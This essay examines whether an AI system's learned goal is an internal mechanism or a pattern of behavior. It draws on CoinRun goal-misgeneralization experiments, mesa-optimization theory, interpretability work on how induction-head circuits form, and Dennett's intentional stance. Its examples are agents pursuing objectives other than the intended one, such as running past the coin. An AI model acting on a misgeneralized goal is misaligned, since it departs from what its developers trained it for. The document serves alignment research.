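# Does a learned goal name a mechanism or a pattern of behavior?

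## Learned goals, circuits and the question between them

A learned goal is what people take a trained AI system to pursue. It may differ from the training objective, which is the loss or reward that training optimizes, and AI safety researchers worry about cases where it does. A system that loses its skills in a new setting can cause an accident, but one that keeps them and pursues something other than its task can do much more harm. So it would be useful to know which goals a given training process produces and how they form.

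Researchers in a separate field, mechanistic interpretability, look inside trained networks for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In some cases they have tracked how a circuit's parts develop during training and found that parts which depend on one another form together. It would be useful to apply such findings to goals, but it is not clear that a finding about a circuit is evidence about a goal, because people usually ascribe goals to a system based on what it does, while they identify circuits by looking inside it.

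### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation that uses a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the colors of the pixels on a video game screen. The network multiplies and adds numbers in a series of layers to produce an output. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with each input, while the weights stay fixed as the network runs.

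Training sets the weights, and the usual method is gradient descent. The programmer chooses a loss L, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. For each weight w, the training program computes the slope ∂L/∂w: how fast the loss would rise if w grew a little and everything else stayed as it was. It then moves every weight a small step downhill,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Then it takes fresh examples and does the same again, many thousands of times.

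The slope for one weight depends on the current values of the others, so how an update changes one part of the network depends on what has already formed in the other parts. The rule also responds only to outputs on the training inputs, so two networks that give identical outputs on all of those inputs have identical loss, however they produce the outputs and whatever they would do on other kinds of input. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes learning algorithms as searches through the space of possible weights. That description is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that the search checks what goal a network has before selecting it.

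In reinforcement learning, the network, now called an agent, acts in an environment and sometimes receives a reward, instead of having its outputs compared with correct answers. Training makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected. The agents in this section have two outputs. The "actor", or policy, gives a probability for each possible next move. The "critic", or value function, estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. When the trained agent plays, the program draws its moves from the actor's probabilities.

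### The CoinRun agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, which are fatal to touch, to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of the game for 200 million time steps, with the coin always in its usual place. Then they moved the coin to random, reachable positions. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, occasionally touching the coin by accident. The team later adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" for this kind of failure,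 in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue the wrong objective.

Shah and colleagues replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a modest change to training removes the failure. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level. Koch and colleagues had already varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, from none to 11 percent, and saw the failure become rarer as the share rose. In a further replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the ordinary agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent, so the ordinary agent's raw score alone does not show that it sought the coin. Its small advantage may come only from skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

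These were small networks in a toy game, and the research has since moved on to prediction. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. CoinRun remains a good example because the agent's goal is hard to identify even though what happened is easy to describe.

We could describe the trained agent as wanting the coin, as wanting to reach the right end of the level, or as wanting nothing and merely having a habit of moving right. All three descriptions predict much the same behavior on the training levels. The agent's behavior when the coin is moved counts heavily against the first, although a stubborn defender could reply that the agent wants the coin but fails to recognize it away from the end wall.

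To narrow down the possible objectives further, Koch and colleagues built levels whose end wall the character could pass through. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it, but theirs reached the wall 114 times and every time passed through it and continued right. The critic's estimates, however, peaked when the character stood just short of the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So two outputs of one trained network pointed to two different objectives, and neither was the coin.

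*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports that the CoinRun agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level". That is convenient shorthand, but it fits badly because the agent runs straight through the end of the level. "Move right" fits better, though it could equally name a goal or a habit. A level where the agent had to go left for a while to get further right would help separate the two. A related experiment by the same team comes close to this test. They trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese, and the agent still went to the corner. Pressing only "up" and "right" will seldom get an agent through a maze, so a habit of moving in certain directions explains the maze agent less well than it explains the CoinRun agent.

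### Goals read off behavior and goals inside the network

Koch and colleagues use "objective" to mean an agent's behavioral objective, an idea they take from the intentional stance. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On their reading, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behavior. They do not assume that the agent represents the goal anywhere in its network, though it may.

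Two years earlier, Hubinger and colleagues had defined a different kind of goal. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". If a trained network does this, the criterion it uses to choose among its options is its inner objective, which they call a "mesa-objective". Gradient descent produces the inner objective, without a programmer writing it, because a network choosing by that criterion did well in training. The inner objective may diverge from the training objective when circumstances change.

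For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system has an inner objective depends on the algorithm it runs. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any search, although its designer searched for a design that would work. The cap still has a behavioral objective in a thin sense. They formally define a behavioral objective as whatever a perfect method for inferring rewards from behavior would recover, which for a bottle cap would be the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. That description is true but useless, which is why the later CoinRun work requires the description to help with prediction.

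In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called the 2019 definition "mechanistic" and argued that once a model selects among many things by some criterion, the criterion "has become an objective of sorts". He also expects training to produce such models, because search is a fairly simple procedure that generalizes well. That expectation is more speculative than the definition. According to the 2019 paper, it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

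Behavior alone often doesn't show whether a system has an inner objective. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* points out that a program that solves mazes might run a systematic search or rely on good rules of thumb. The essay conjectures that systems that behave in a goal-directed way will also be goal-directed internally, at least when their goals are complicated enough and their environments diverse enough.

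It is unclear whether the CoinRun agent has an inner objective. The critic is a possible candidate because it scores situations, but the agent does not use that score when it moves, and in the levels with the permeable wall it moved against the score every time. The actor might contain its own criterion, or it might map images to moves without comparing options. Koch and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimization of the kind Hubinger and his co-authors describe.

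### Components, circuits, probes and interventions

Settling such a question requires looking inside the network. Researchers work with components, which can be single neurons, whole channels of a layer, or directions in the space of activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) groups several of these under the word "feature" and notes that a researcher can intervene on each of them. Several components form a circuit when together they carry out an identifiable computation, such as turning a patch of pixels into a signal that a hazard lies ahead, which then influences the choice of move.

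In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues did early work of this kind on their own CoinRun network. They sorted the activations of one middle layer into features and labeled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One feature responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, and others to the edges of platforms. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and the critic's estimate of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step. So the network had something like a coin detector, which raised its estimate of success. This doesn't show that the coin was the network's goal. In the training levels, a coin in view meant that the end was near, which would be just as useful to a network that had learned to reach the right-hand wall as to one that had learned to reach the coin.

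A probe is a more formal way to test what information a network's activations contain. The researcher records activations for many inputs, labels each input by some property, such as whether a coin is visible, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about that property, but the network may not use it. In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall appear together on ordinary levels, so a probe trained to detect the coin might detect the wall instead.

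An intervention tests whether a network uses a feature. The researcher changes activations or weights and checks whether behavior changes as predicted. Hilton and colleagues edited weights by hand to blind their agent to buzzsaws. The agent died on a buzzsaw in 0.37 percent of 10,000 levels before the edit and 12.76 percent afterwards, while its other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature they had labeled "buzzsaw" had the function they thought it had. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it died on them in 32.20 percent of levels. The edit caused less than half as large an increase in buzzsaw deaths as invisibility did, so the network must have had other means of detecting buzzsaws.

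*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) uses the term "circuit completeness" for the assumption that fails in such a case, which is that the components under study account for every causal pathway. Researchers make the same assumption, often without stating it, when they use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field that first asked whether a network encodes a property, then whether a component causes a behavior, and now which algorithm connects input to output. Saying that a network has an inner objective is a claim about its algorithm, and a probe that finds a coin or an edit that hides a buzzsaw is not enough to establish it.

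### From the growth of circuits to the growth of goals

Researchers can use these methods on a network during training as well as afterward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls the study of how mechanisms emerge over training "developmental interpretability". One aim of this study is to learn which stages come before the formation of a given mechanism. The mechanism in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) is a two-layer circuit, and presumably neither part is any use alone. This makes it a natural place to look for joint formation, in which progress on each part of a mechanism strengthens the training signal for the other parts.

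Suppose somebody showed the same for the CoinRun agent, finding that the components that move it right formed together and that each was of little use before the rest were in place. That would be a fact about the history of some weights. If the agent's goal is a pattern in its behavior across many levels, the pattern need not have parts that correspond to those components, and it may have a different history. If the goal is an inner objective, then something in the network holds a criterion and something applies it, and one can at least ask whether these formed together, once there is evidence that they exist. If the agent has only a habit of moving right, the finding about the circuit could be correct even though the agent has no goal. The open question is whether anything follows about how a goal forms if the parts of a circuit form together.

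## How interdependent parts of a circuit form together

Joint formation can occur with as few as two numbers. Suppose a network has only two weights, x and y, and outputs their product, which should equal 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − xy)²,

and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

dx/dt = y(1 − xy) and dy/dt = x(1 − xy),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The factor (1 − xy) is the remaining error. The other factor links the two weights, because x grows in proportion to y, and y in proportion to x. While y is close to zero, changing x hardly affects the output, so x gets almost no training signal however wrong it is.

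If both weights start at 0.01, they stay equal, and their product p follows dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), so it reaches half its target at t = ½ ln 9,999 ≈ 4.6. If y is instead held at 1 from the beginning, x grows at the rate 1 − x and reaches one half at t = ln 1.98 ≈ 0.68, nearly seven times sooner. Holding y fixed is the simplest case of clamping, in which a researcher keeps part of a network at set values throughout training to see how the rest develops.

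Clamping also changes the shape of the curve. With y held at 1, x grows fastest at the start and then slows down. With both weights free, each has grown tenfold by t = 2.3, to about 0.1, but their product is only 0.01 and the loss has fallen by 2 percent. The product then climbs from 12 to 88 percent of its target between t = 3.6 and t = 5.6. The loss therefore plateaus and then drops suddenly, even though both weights grow at an almost constant percentage rate for most of the plateau.

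A third factor makes the plateau much longer. With the loss ½(1 − xyz)² and x, y and z all starting at 0.01, the product reaches half its target only at t ≈ 99, because each number's growth rate depends on the product of the other two, which are both small at first. Holding one of the three at 1 brings the time back down to 4.6.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives an exact theory for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, and finds the same long plateaus and rapid transitions. Ordinary networks are nonlinear, which makes them harder to analyze. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), no one has yet proved that deeper nonlinear networks go through such a series of plateaus throughout training.

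### From two numbers to matrices

Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris worked out the matrix version in 2022, in a toy model that *What needs to go right for an induction head?* later extended. Their target is a grid of numbers in which each entry is a product, aᵢbⱼ. Such a grid is a matrix of rank 1. The learner has two lists of numbers, u and v, and its loss is the squared error summed over the grid, ½ Σ(aᵢbⱼ − uᵢvⱼ)². Gradient descent changes u at the rate

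du/dt = (b·v) a − |v|² u,

and v by the mirror image of this rule. The first term pulls u toward the correct list a, with a strength b·v that measures how far v already points along b. The second term shrinks u.

Two long lists of random numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so b·v starts near zero and the shrinking term dominates. The loss falls a little as the random starting values shrink, then levels off. Meanwhile, the first term adds small amounts of a to u. This strengthens the pull of v toward b, which strengthens the pull of u toward a. Once these correct components are larger than what remains of the random starting values, they grow exponentially and the loss drops abruptly.

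A matrix of higher rank is a sum of several such products, and the learner gets as many pairs of lists as the target needs. With lists of 100 numbers, Jermyn and Shlegeris still saw a plateau at rank 10, but not at the full rank of 100. A hundred random lists of 100 numbers already cover every direction, so each part of the target produces a usable training signal from the first step. The pairs also learn at different speeds, which makes any drop more gradual. But when they replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, a plateau came back even at full rank.

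In the full-rank case, u and v still depend on each other, yet the loss curve has no plateau. So a smooth loss curve does not rule out that interdependent parts formed together.

### The induction-head experiment

Today's language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with "keys" from earlier positions, and copies "values" from the positions that match best. An induction head uses this process to continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head predicts B. This is a simple form of in-context learning, using information in the input without changing the weights.

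Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that language models abruptly acquire the ability to predict B after A when A B appeared earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the transition in their models at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and before then the earlier A B did not help the models. Olsson's team also changed the architecture so that one layer could do a job that normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

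In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Aaditya Singh and colleagues analyzed the parts of the circuit. They trained an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each, small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character that matched one of the first two. The network had to output the matching character's label. There were 50 characters and five labels, and the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing the characters' labels didn't help.

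Guessing among five labels gives 20 percent accuracy. The network soon reached 50 percent by putting equal weight on the two labels in the sequence, and stayed there for a long time. Then accuracy jumped to 99.99 percent, and the network also handled characters and pairs of labels held out of training.

The team broke the finished circuit into five computations. An example sequence is "A 0 B 1 A", where letters stand for characters and digits for labels.

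1. At the position of each label, a head in Layer 1 attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information to the label's position, so the position of "0" now also carries "A".
3. A head in Layer 2 reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the activations.
4. It matches the query from the final "A" with the key at the position that now carries "A".
5. It copies the label at that position, "0", to the output.

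The previous-token subcircuit consists of steps 1 and 2. The matching subcircuit consists of the reading of queries and keys in step 3, together with step 4. The copying subcircuit consists of the reading of values and step 5. The team found this grouping by clamping different steps throughout training, in a network with a single active Layer 2 head.

| What the team clamped | What still had to form | What the loss did |
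|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1 only | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
| Previous-token subcircuit | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying subcircuit | Previous-token and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
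| Previous-token and matching | Copying | Smooth decline with no plateau |

The shape of the curves is better evidence than faster learning, since a network with less left to learn should finish sooner anyway. If matching and copying formed independently, supplying one would not change the other's curve, but the plateau disappears. The team also supplied the matching step in weaker and stronger versions. As they made it weaker, the smooth decline became slower and eventually turned back into the usual plateau and drop, as expected if progress in matching strengthens the training signal for copying. None of these clamps left the previous-token subcircuit to form by itself, so the claim that it would grow smoothly alone is an inference.

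When the team increased the number of labels, copying took much longer to learn, although most earlier work had treated it as easy and concentrated on matching. Matching took no longer to learn than before. Increasing the number of characters slowed matching but not copying. Both changes delayed the jump in accuracy, so the team could not have told from the time of the jump alone which part was slow.

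### Why clamping is causal evidence

Researchers can track one part of a network without clamping anything during training if they have checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different moments in training. They usually repair the other parts in each checkpoint and measure how well the network then performs. In the two-number model, this means setting y to 1 at each checkpoint and looking at x. At t = 2.3, x is about 0.1, so it seems to grow slowly. But in a run with y clamped at 1 from the start, x reaches about 0.90 by the same time. The checkpoint shows how far x got while y was small, but not how fast x would have grown otherwise.

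Singh's team ran this comparison on their transformer. In checkpoint measurements, copying developed sooner than the rest of the circuit but still appeared to jump. Under clamping, it grew smoothly. Removing a head from a finished model has a limitation similar to that of checkpoint measurements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the removal shows the head is necessary at that checkpoint, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

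Clamping also has problems. The team first tried fixing the weights of Layer 1 to those of a finished network. The rest of the new network learned quickly if the finished one had started from the same random weights, and much more slowly if it had not, because Layer 2 has to read information from wherever Layer 1 writes it. They therefore clamped activations instead. Their clamp on the previous-token subcircuit also separated two signals that are normally mixed, which made the task a little easier. Clamping activations also requires knowing what the finished part computes, which is realistic for a two-layer network but much less so for a large one. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) intervenes throughout training in models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, but it suppresses copying by masking part of the loss and does not supply finished parts.

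### Hidden progress and the order of formation

In the two-number model, the weights grow during the plateau while the loss hardly moves. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for similar progress in a one-layer transformer that had to add neighboring numbers in a list, modulo 17. They measured the share of attention that fell on the numbers needed for each sum. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss barely fell. Multiplying attention to the right positions by ten from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer.

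They also gave new networks finished parts and trained the remainder. Networks given finished attention had no significant plateau, but those given a finished multilayer perceptron, the block that processes what attention has gathered, still had one. In the two-number model, supplying either part speeds up the other, so these results fit better with one slow part than with two parts that hold each other back equally. A plateau followed by a drop therefore does not establish that the parts formed together. Progress can also be hidden in parity learning, where a network must work out whether an odd number of certain input bits are on. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a 2022 finding that training on this task gradually amplifies a signal, called the Fourier gap, that the loss curve does not show.

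In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived the order in which the parts of an induction head form. They simplified the architecture until three numbers described the whole circuit. These numbers correspond closely to the previous-token, matching and copying subcircuits, and training only them produced the induction head slightly sooner than training everything. They then proved that, with idealized data and weights that start at exactly zero, copying always forms first, matching second and the previous-token part last. The total time they take to form grows with the square of the number of character-label pairs in the input.

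If both weights in the xy model started at exactly zero, they would stay there. The induction circuit can start to form because untrained attention spreads evenly over the input, so its average contains a little information about the right label. Copying that average is already slightly better than outputting nothing. Once copying works, there is a training signal for matching, and once both work, there is a very strong signal for the previous-token part. This probably also explains the 50 percent plateau in the earlier experiment, where the network had learned to output labels from the sequence but not to pick the right one. "Form together" is therefore a little misleading for this circuit, because its parts form in sequence. Copying can start without the other parts, and the mutual dependence is strongest toward the end.

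If progress accumulates during the plateau, the sudden drop should not need any special data to trigger it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports this. The training examples that most influenced the induction head were spread evenly over the whole of training, and influential examples from earlier or later stages still worked when the researchers moved them into the transition window. The induction head continued to develop even when 95 percent of the examples in that window were masked. However, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found that giving extra weight to induction examples early in training delayed the head or prevented it from forming, while doing so later sped it up. The effect of an example therefore seems to depend on which parts of the circuit have already formed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every useful example adds a little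 to a running total.

### Cooperation and competition between strategies

The 2024 experiment left the network only one good way to solve its task, but Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) allowed two in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They kept each character's label fixed throughout training and always included a matching character in the sequence, so a network could either read the label off the sequence or memorize it. The network first read labels off the sequence, using an induction circuit. Later this strategy faded and was replaced by a hybrid, in which the network relied on memorized labels but needed the right label to be present in the sequence.

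The two strategies used nearly the same Layer 2. Putting the final Layer 2 weights into earlier checkpoints hardly changed behavior after the initial transition, even at checkpoints where the in-context strategy still dominated. The change was in Layer 1, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

To test whether sharing helped, the team trained new networks on data that only the in-context strategy could solve. These networks got stuck on a long plateau, but they learned quickly when Layer 2 was clamped to weights from the end of the earlier run. Those weights might have helped only because the earlier network had once used the in-context strategy, so the team repeated the test with weights from a network that had seen only data suited to the hybrid. Weights taken between about 10 and 32 million training sequences still worked, but earlier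 and later ones did not. Once the hybrid had fully formed, the in-context strategy did not appear, even on data that allowed it.

Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and they reproduced it in a toy model with two products that share some of their factors. Guided by the toy model, they also made the in-context strategy last by showing exactly the same image in the sequence and in the question, both in the small network and in a 12-layer one.

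These results complicate the 2024 picture, in which the parts of one circuit strengthen one another's training signal. Here, a different strategy also contributed to the growth of one part of the induction circuit, so studying that circuit alone would have missed some of the reason it formed. The shared layer also stayed much the same while the network's behavior changed, so finding the layer would not show which strategy the network was using.

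Parts can also appear in close succession without needing each other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The network began to improve rapidly on the rarer task only when it had finished learning the common one. They call this the "Domino effect". They saw the same effect when one task was built out of others, so we can't tell from the sequence alone whether the later task depends on the earlier one or is just rarer.

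They attribute the effect in unrelated tasks to competition for updates. When an optimizer uses only the sign of each slope, the task with the larger slopes determines almost every update until it is nearly complete. In their simplified model, this kind of optimizer produced a clear Domino effect, plain gradient descent did not, and Adam fell in between. Singh's networks used Adam, so the competition matters for clamping too. Clamping a common skill at its finished level removes the competition, so a rare skill will form sooner even if it doesn't use the common one. Clamping the common skill at its untrained level would help show whether the rare skill depends on it, because a dependent skill should then fail to form, while an unrelated one should form normally.

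### What a joint-formation result presupposes

To claim that parts formed together, one needs to describe them without mentioning the final behavior. If "the matching part has formed" just meant "the network now answers correctly", the part and the behavior would arrive at the same time by definition. Singh's team could avoid this problem because one can describe attention to the previous token without knowing the network's accuracy. It is harder to describe the parts of a goal without mentioning the final behavior.

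The description must also specify whether a part is a particular component or a role that different components can fill. In the two-layer transformer, every Layer 2 head showed some induction behavior, and removing any one of them except the strongest made almost no difference. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer network that can form three different induction circuits, with the random starting weights affecting which one emerges. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three language models of about a billion parameters each and found that induction appeared early, but the heads responsible for it kept changing. In one model, the two strongest early heads had lost nearly all of their induction behavior by the end of training. Tracing only the final heads back through training would therefore miss much of the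 history of induction.

The parts must also need one another, which can be defined in different ways. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a preprint, counts a component as part of a circuit only if removing it alone destroys the ability. Few heads in Singh's network would pass that test, although the network needs both matching and copying. The preprint also reports that parts with some independent use form early, and that partial progress earns a reward in every step except the last. This fits the order Muşat's team derived.

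Needing a part to perform a task is also different from needing it to learn the task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) took language models from just before a sudden gain in ability and gave them attention patterns from just after it. Doing this for several heads together recovered the gain, so the ability depended on all of them jointly. This does not show that the growth of one head strengthened the training signal for another. The two kinds of need coincide in the xy model because the same multiplication produces the output and links the gradients, but only an intervention during training can show that they coincide in a real network.

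Finally, researchers need a measure of each part's progress other than the loss, and the obvious ones can mislead. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found heads in one language model, early in training, that attended strongly to the previous token, yet removing them did not harm the model's predictions. In another model, heads that would later attend to the first token showed almost no sign of it yet, but removing them clearly lowered accuracy. Measuring the effect of removing a part seems safer than measuring attention, but it can miss progress in a part whose partners haven't developed. In the two-number model at t = 2.3, x has grown tenfold, but setting it to zero raises the loss by only about 2 percent because y is still small. To measure a part's progress before its partners have developed, a researcher has to supply the partners.

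## How goals are ascribed from behavior

Anyone asking whether the parts of a goal formed together must first say what the goal is. Dennett developed the everyday habit of inferring goals from behavior into a theory, and several groups have since expressed parts of that theory as formulas.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent could predict its next move in three ways. From the physical stance, the opponent uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is far too slow during a game, but it is the right approach if the machine has overheated. From the design stance, the opponent assumes that the machine works as intended and traces the program's instructions to find the move they produce. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the wiring and the program,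 assumes that the machine knows the rules and wants to win, and looks for its best move. Against a good program, only the intentional stance is practical for a human player.

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes how such a prediction works. The observer treats the object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the object will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do. Suppose the CoinRun agent wants to get to the right and a buzzsaw lies ahead. It ought to believe that the buzzsaw is there, so the observer predicts that it will jump. The observer can make this prediction without examining the agent's weights.

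The method is easy to abuse. Dennett imagines someone saying that a lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, which everybody already knew. Dennett therefore counts something as an intentional system only if the method yields many reliable predictions of its behavior.

Dennett denies that this makes goals convenient fictions. His position draws on two opposing views of belief. On one, whether a person believes something is a matter of internal fact, like whether they have a virus, while on the other it is more like whether they have style. Dennett takes beliefs and desires to be objective, but he thinks an observer can detect them only from the intentional stance and confirm them only by successful prediction.

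His argument uses a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. A woman's husband phones to say he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, and the human's success would look like magic to it. The husband could take many different routes and the bottle would still arrive, a regularity that a Martian who followed only the particles would miss.

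In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, and that it may be real even if the description gets some items wrong. He accepts that, as a result, two observers might ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same person, each making different errors, and there might be no further fact about which of them is right.

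Of Daniel Dennett's examples, the chess program bears most directly on circuits. It appears in his review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, which defends the idea that beliefs and desires are sentence-like structures in the head. A programmer had complained that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program encoded that aim. The tendency was a by-product of other calculations, and might come from a rule that rewards mobile pieces combined with a search that looks only a few moves ahead.

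If training had produced that program, nobody could find when the part that encodes bringing the queen out early formed, because there is no such part. A chess program of that kind does, however, use a scoring rule for positions to choose its moves, so it has an inner objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. The example shows that a useful goal ascription can lack a counterpart inside the system, but not that it usually does.

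### Agents and devices

Dennett says that the intentional stance is worth taking when it predicts better than the alternatives, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer records an object's moves and considers two hypotheses. A "device" maps what it senses straight to a move, while an "agent" chooses moves that serve some goal. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

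P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the recorded moves averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over the devices.

One test compared two hypotheses about an object moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the object could respond only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. Under the agent hypothesis, it headed for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some rate of error. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were more than a hundred million times as probable under the device hypothesis as under the agent hypothesis. When it went straight to a balloon, its moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because simple reactions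 would hardly ever have led it there.

Whether an observer classifies an object as an agent or a device depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. In one run, the object moved toward one balloon and then turned toward another. The observer classified it as a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, and clearly as an agent if they could switch goals. Another object turned whenever it met a wall. The observer classified it as a device, but the only goals on the list were balloons, so the observer could not have ascribed the goal "avoid walls" to it.

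Counting every computer program as a possible device, and giving shorter programs more weight, doesn't solve the problem. Some of those programs plan routes to balloons, so a device can imitate any agent, and the only penalty is the fixed length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalizing slow programs as well, which restores a difference between agents and devices but makes it depend on how much computation planning takes.

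They also point out that an agent in this sense need not plan. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a policy network that can play well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. "It wants to win at Go" describes this network far more briefly than a list of its weights does, but leaves open whether the network has an inner objective.

### A score for the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a particular goal predicts a system's choices. They express the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. They then consider systems that do more or less well by U and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, such a system picks action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β·U(s, a)), where U(s, a) is the utility to expect from that action. When β is zero the choice is random,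 and as β grows the system picks the best action more and more reliably. The score is

max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s)] − ln(1/n),

where π_β(a | s) is the predicted probability of the action the system really took, E is the average over its choices, and n is the number of options. So the score measures how much better the goal predicts the system than blind guessing does.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, each equally often. The mouse turns toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and let q be the predicted probability that it turns toward the cheese. The average log-probability of its actual choices is

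0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.8. Since q = e^β / (e^β + e^−β), this means that e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2. The maximum is −H(0.8) ≈ −0.50, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a choice made with probability p. Blind guessing gives −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. The score is therefore ln 2 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.19 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. This agrees with the paper's figure, although the paper labels the best-fitting mouse with an expected utility of 0.8, when its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

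A score of 0.19 means that each choice multiplies the odds that the mouse is after the cheese, rather than turning at random, by about 1.2 on average. After ten choices the odds are about seven to one. A mouse that always turned toward the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69, but so would one that always turned away, with a large negative β, because the cheese's position predicts its choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark cases where the mouse turns away.

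The calculation uses only the choice probabilities. Suppose one mouse-like robot follows a lookup table with two rows: if the cheese is on the left, go left with probability 0.8, and if it is on the right, go right with probability 0.8. A second robot simulates both moves, compares the outcomes, and picks the move that gets the cheese, but it slips and goes the wrong way a fifth of the time. Both robots score 0.19, although only the second has an inner objective.

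In a richer environment, an observer could infer more from behavior. With 20 independent yes-or-no cues, a full lookup table needs about a million rows. If a network too small to store them still behaves well in every case, it must be using a more compact method, which could still be a small set of good rules of thumb.

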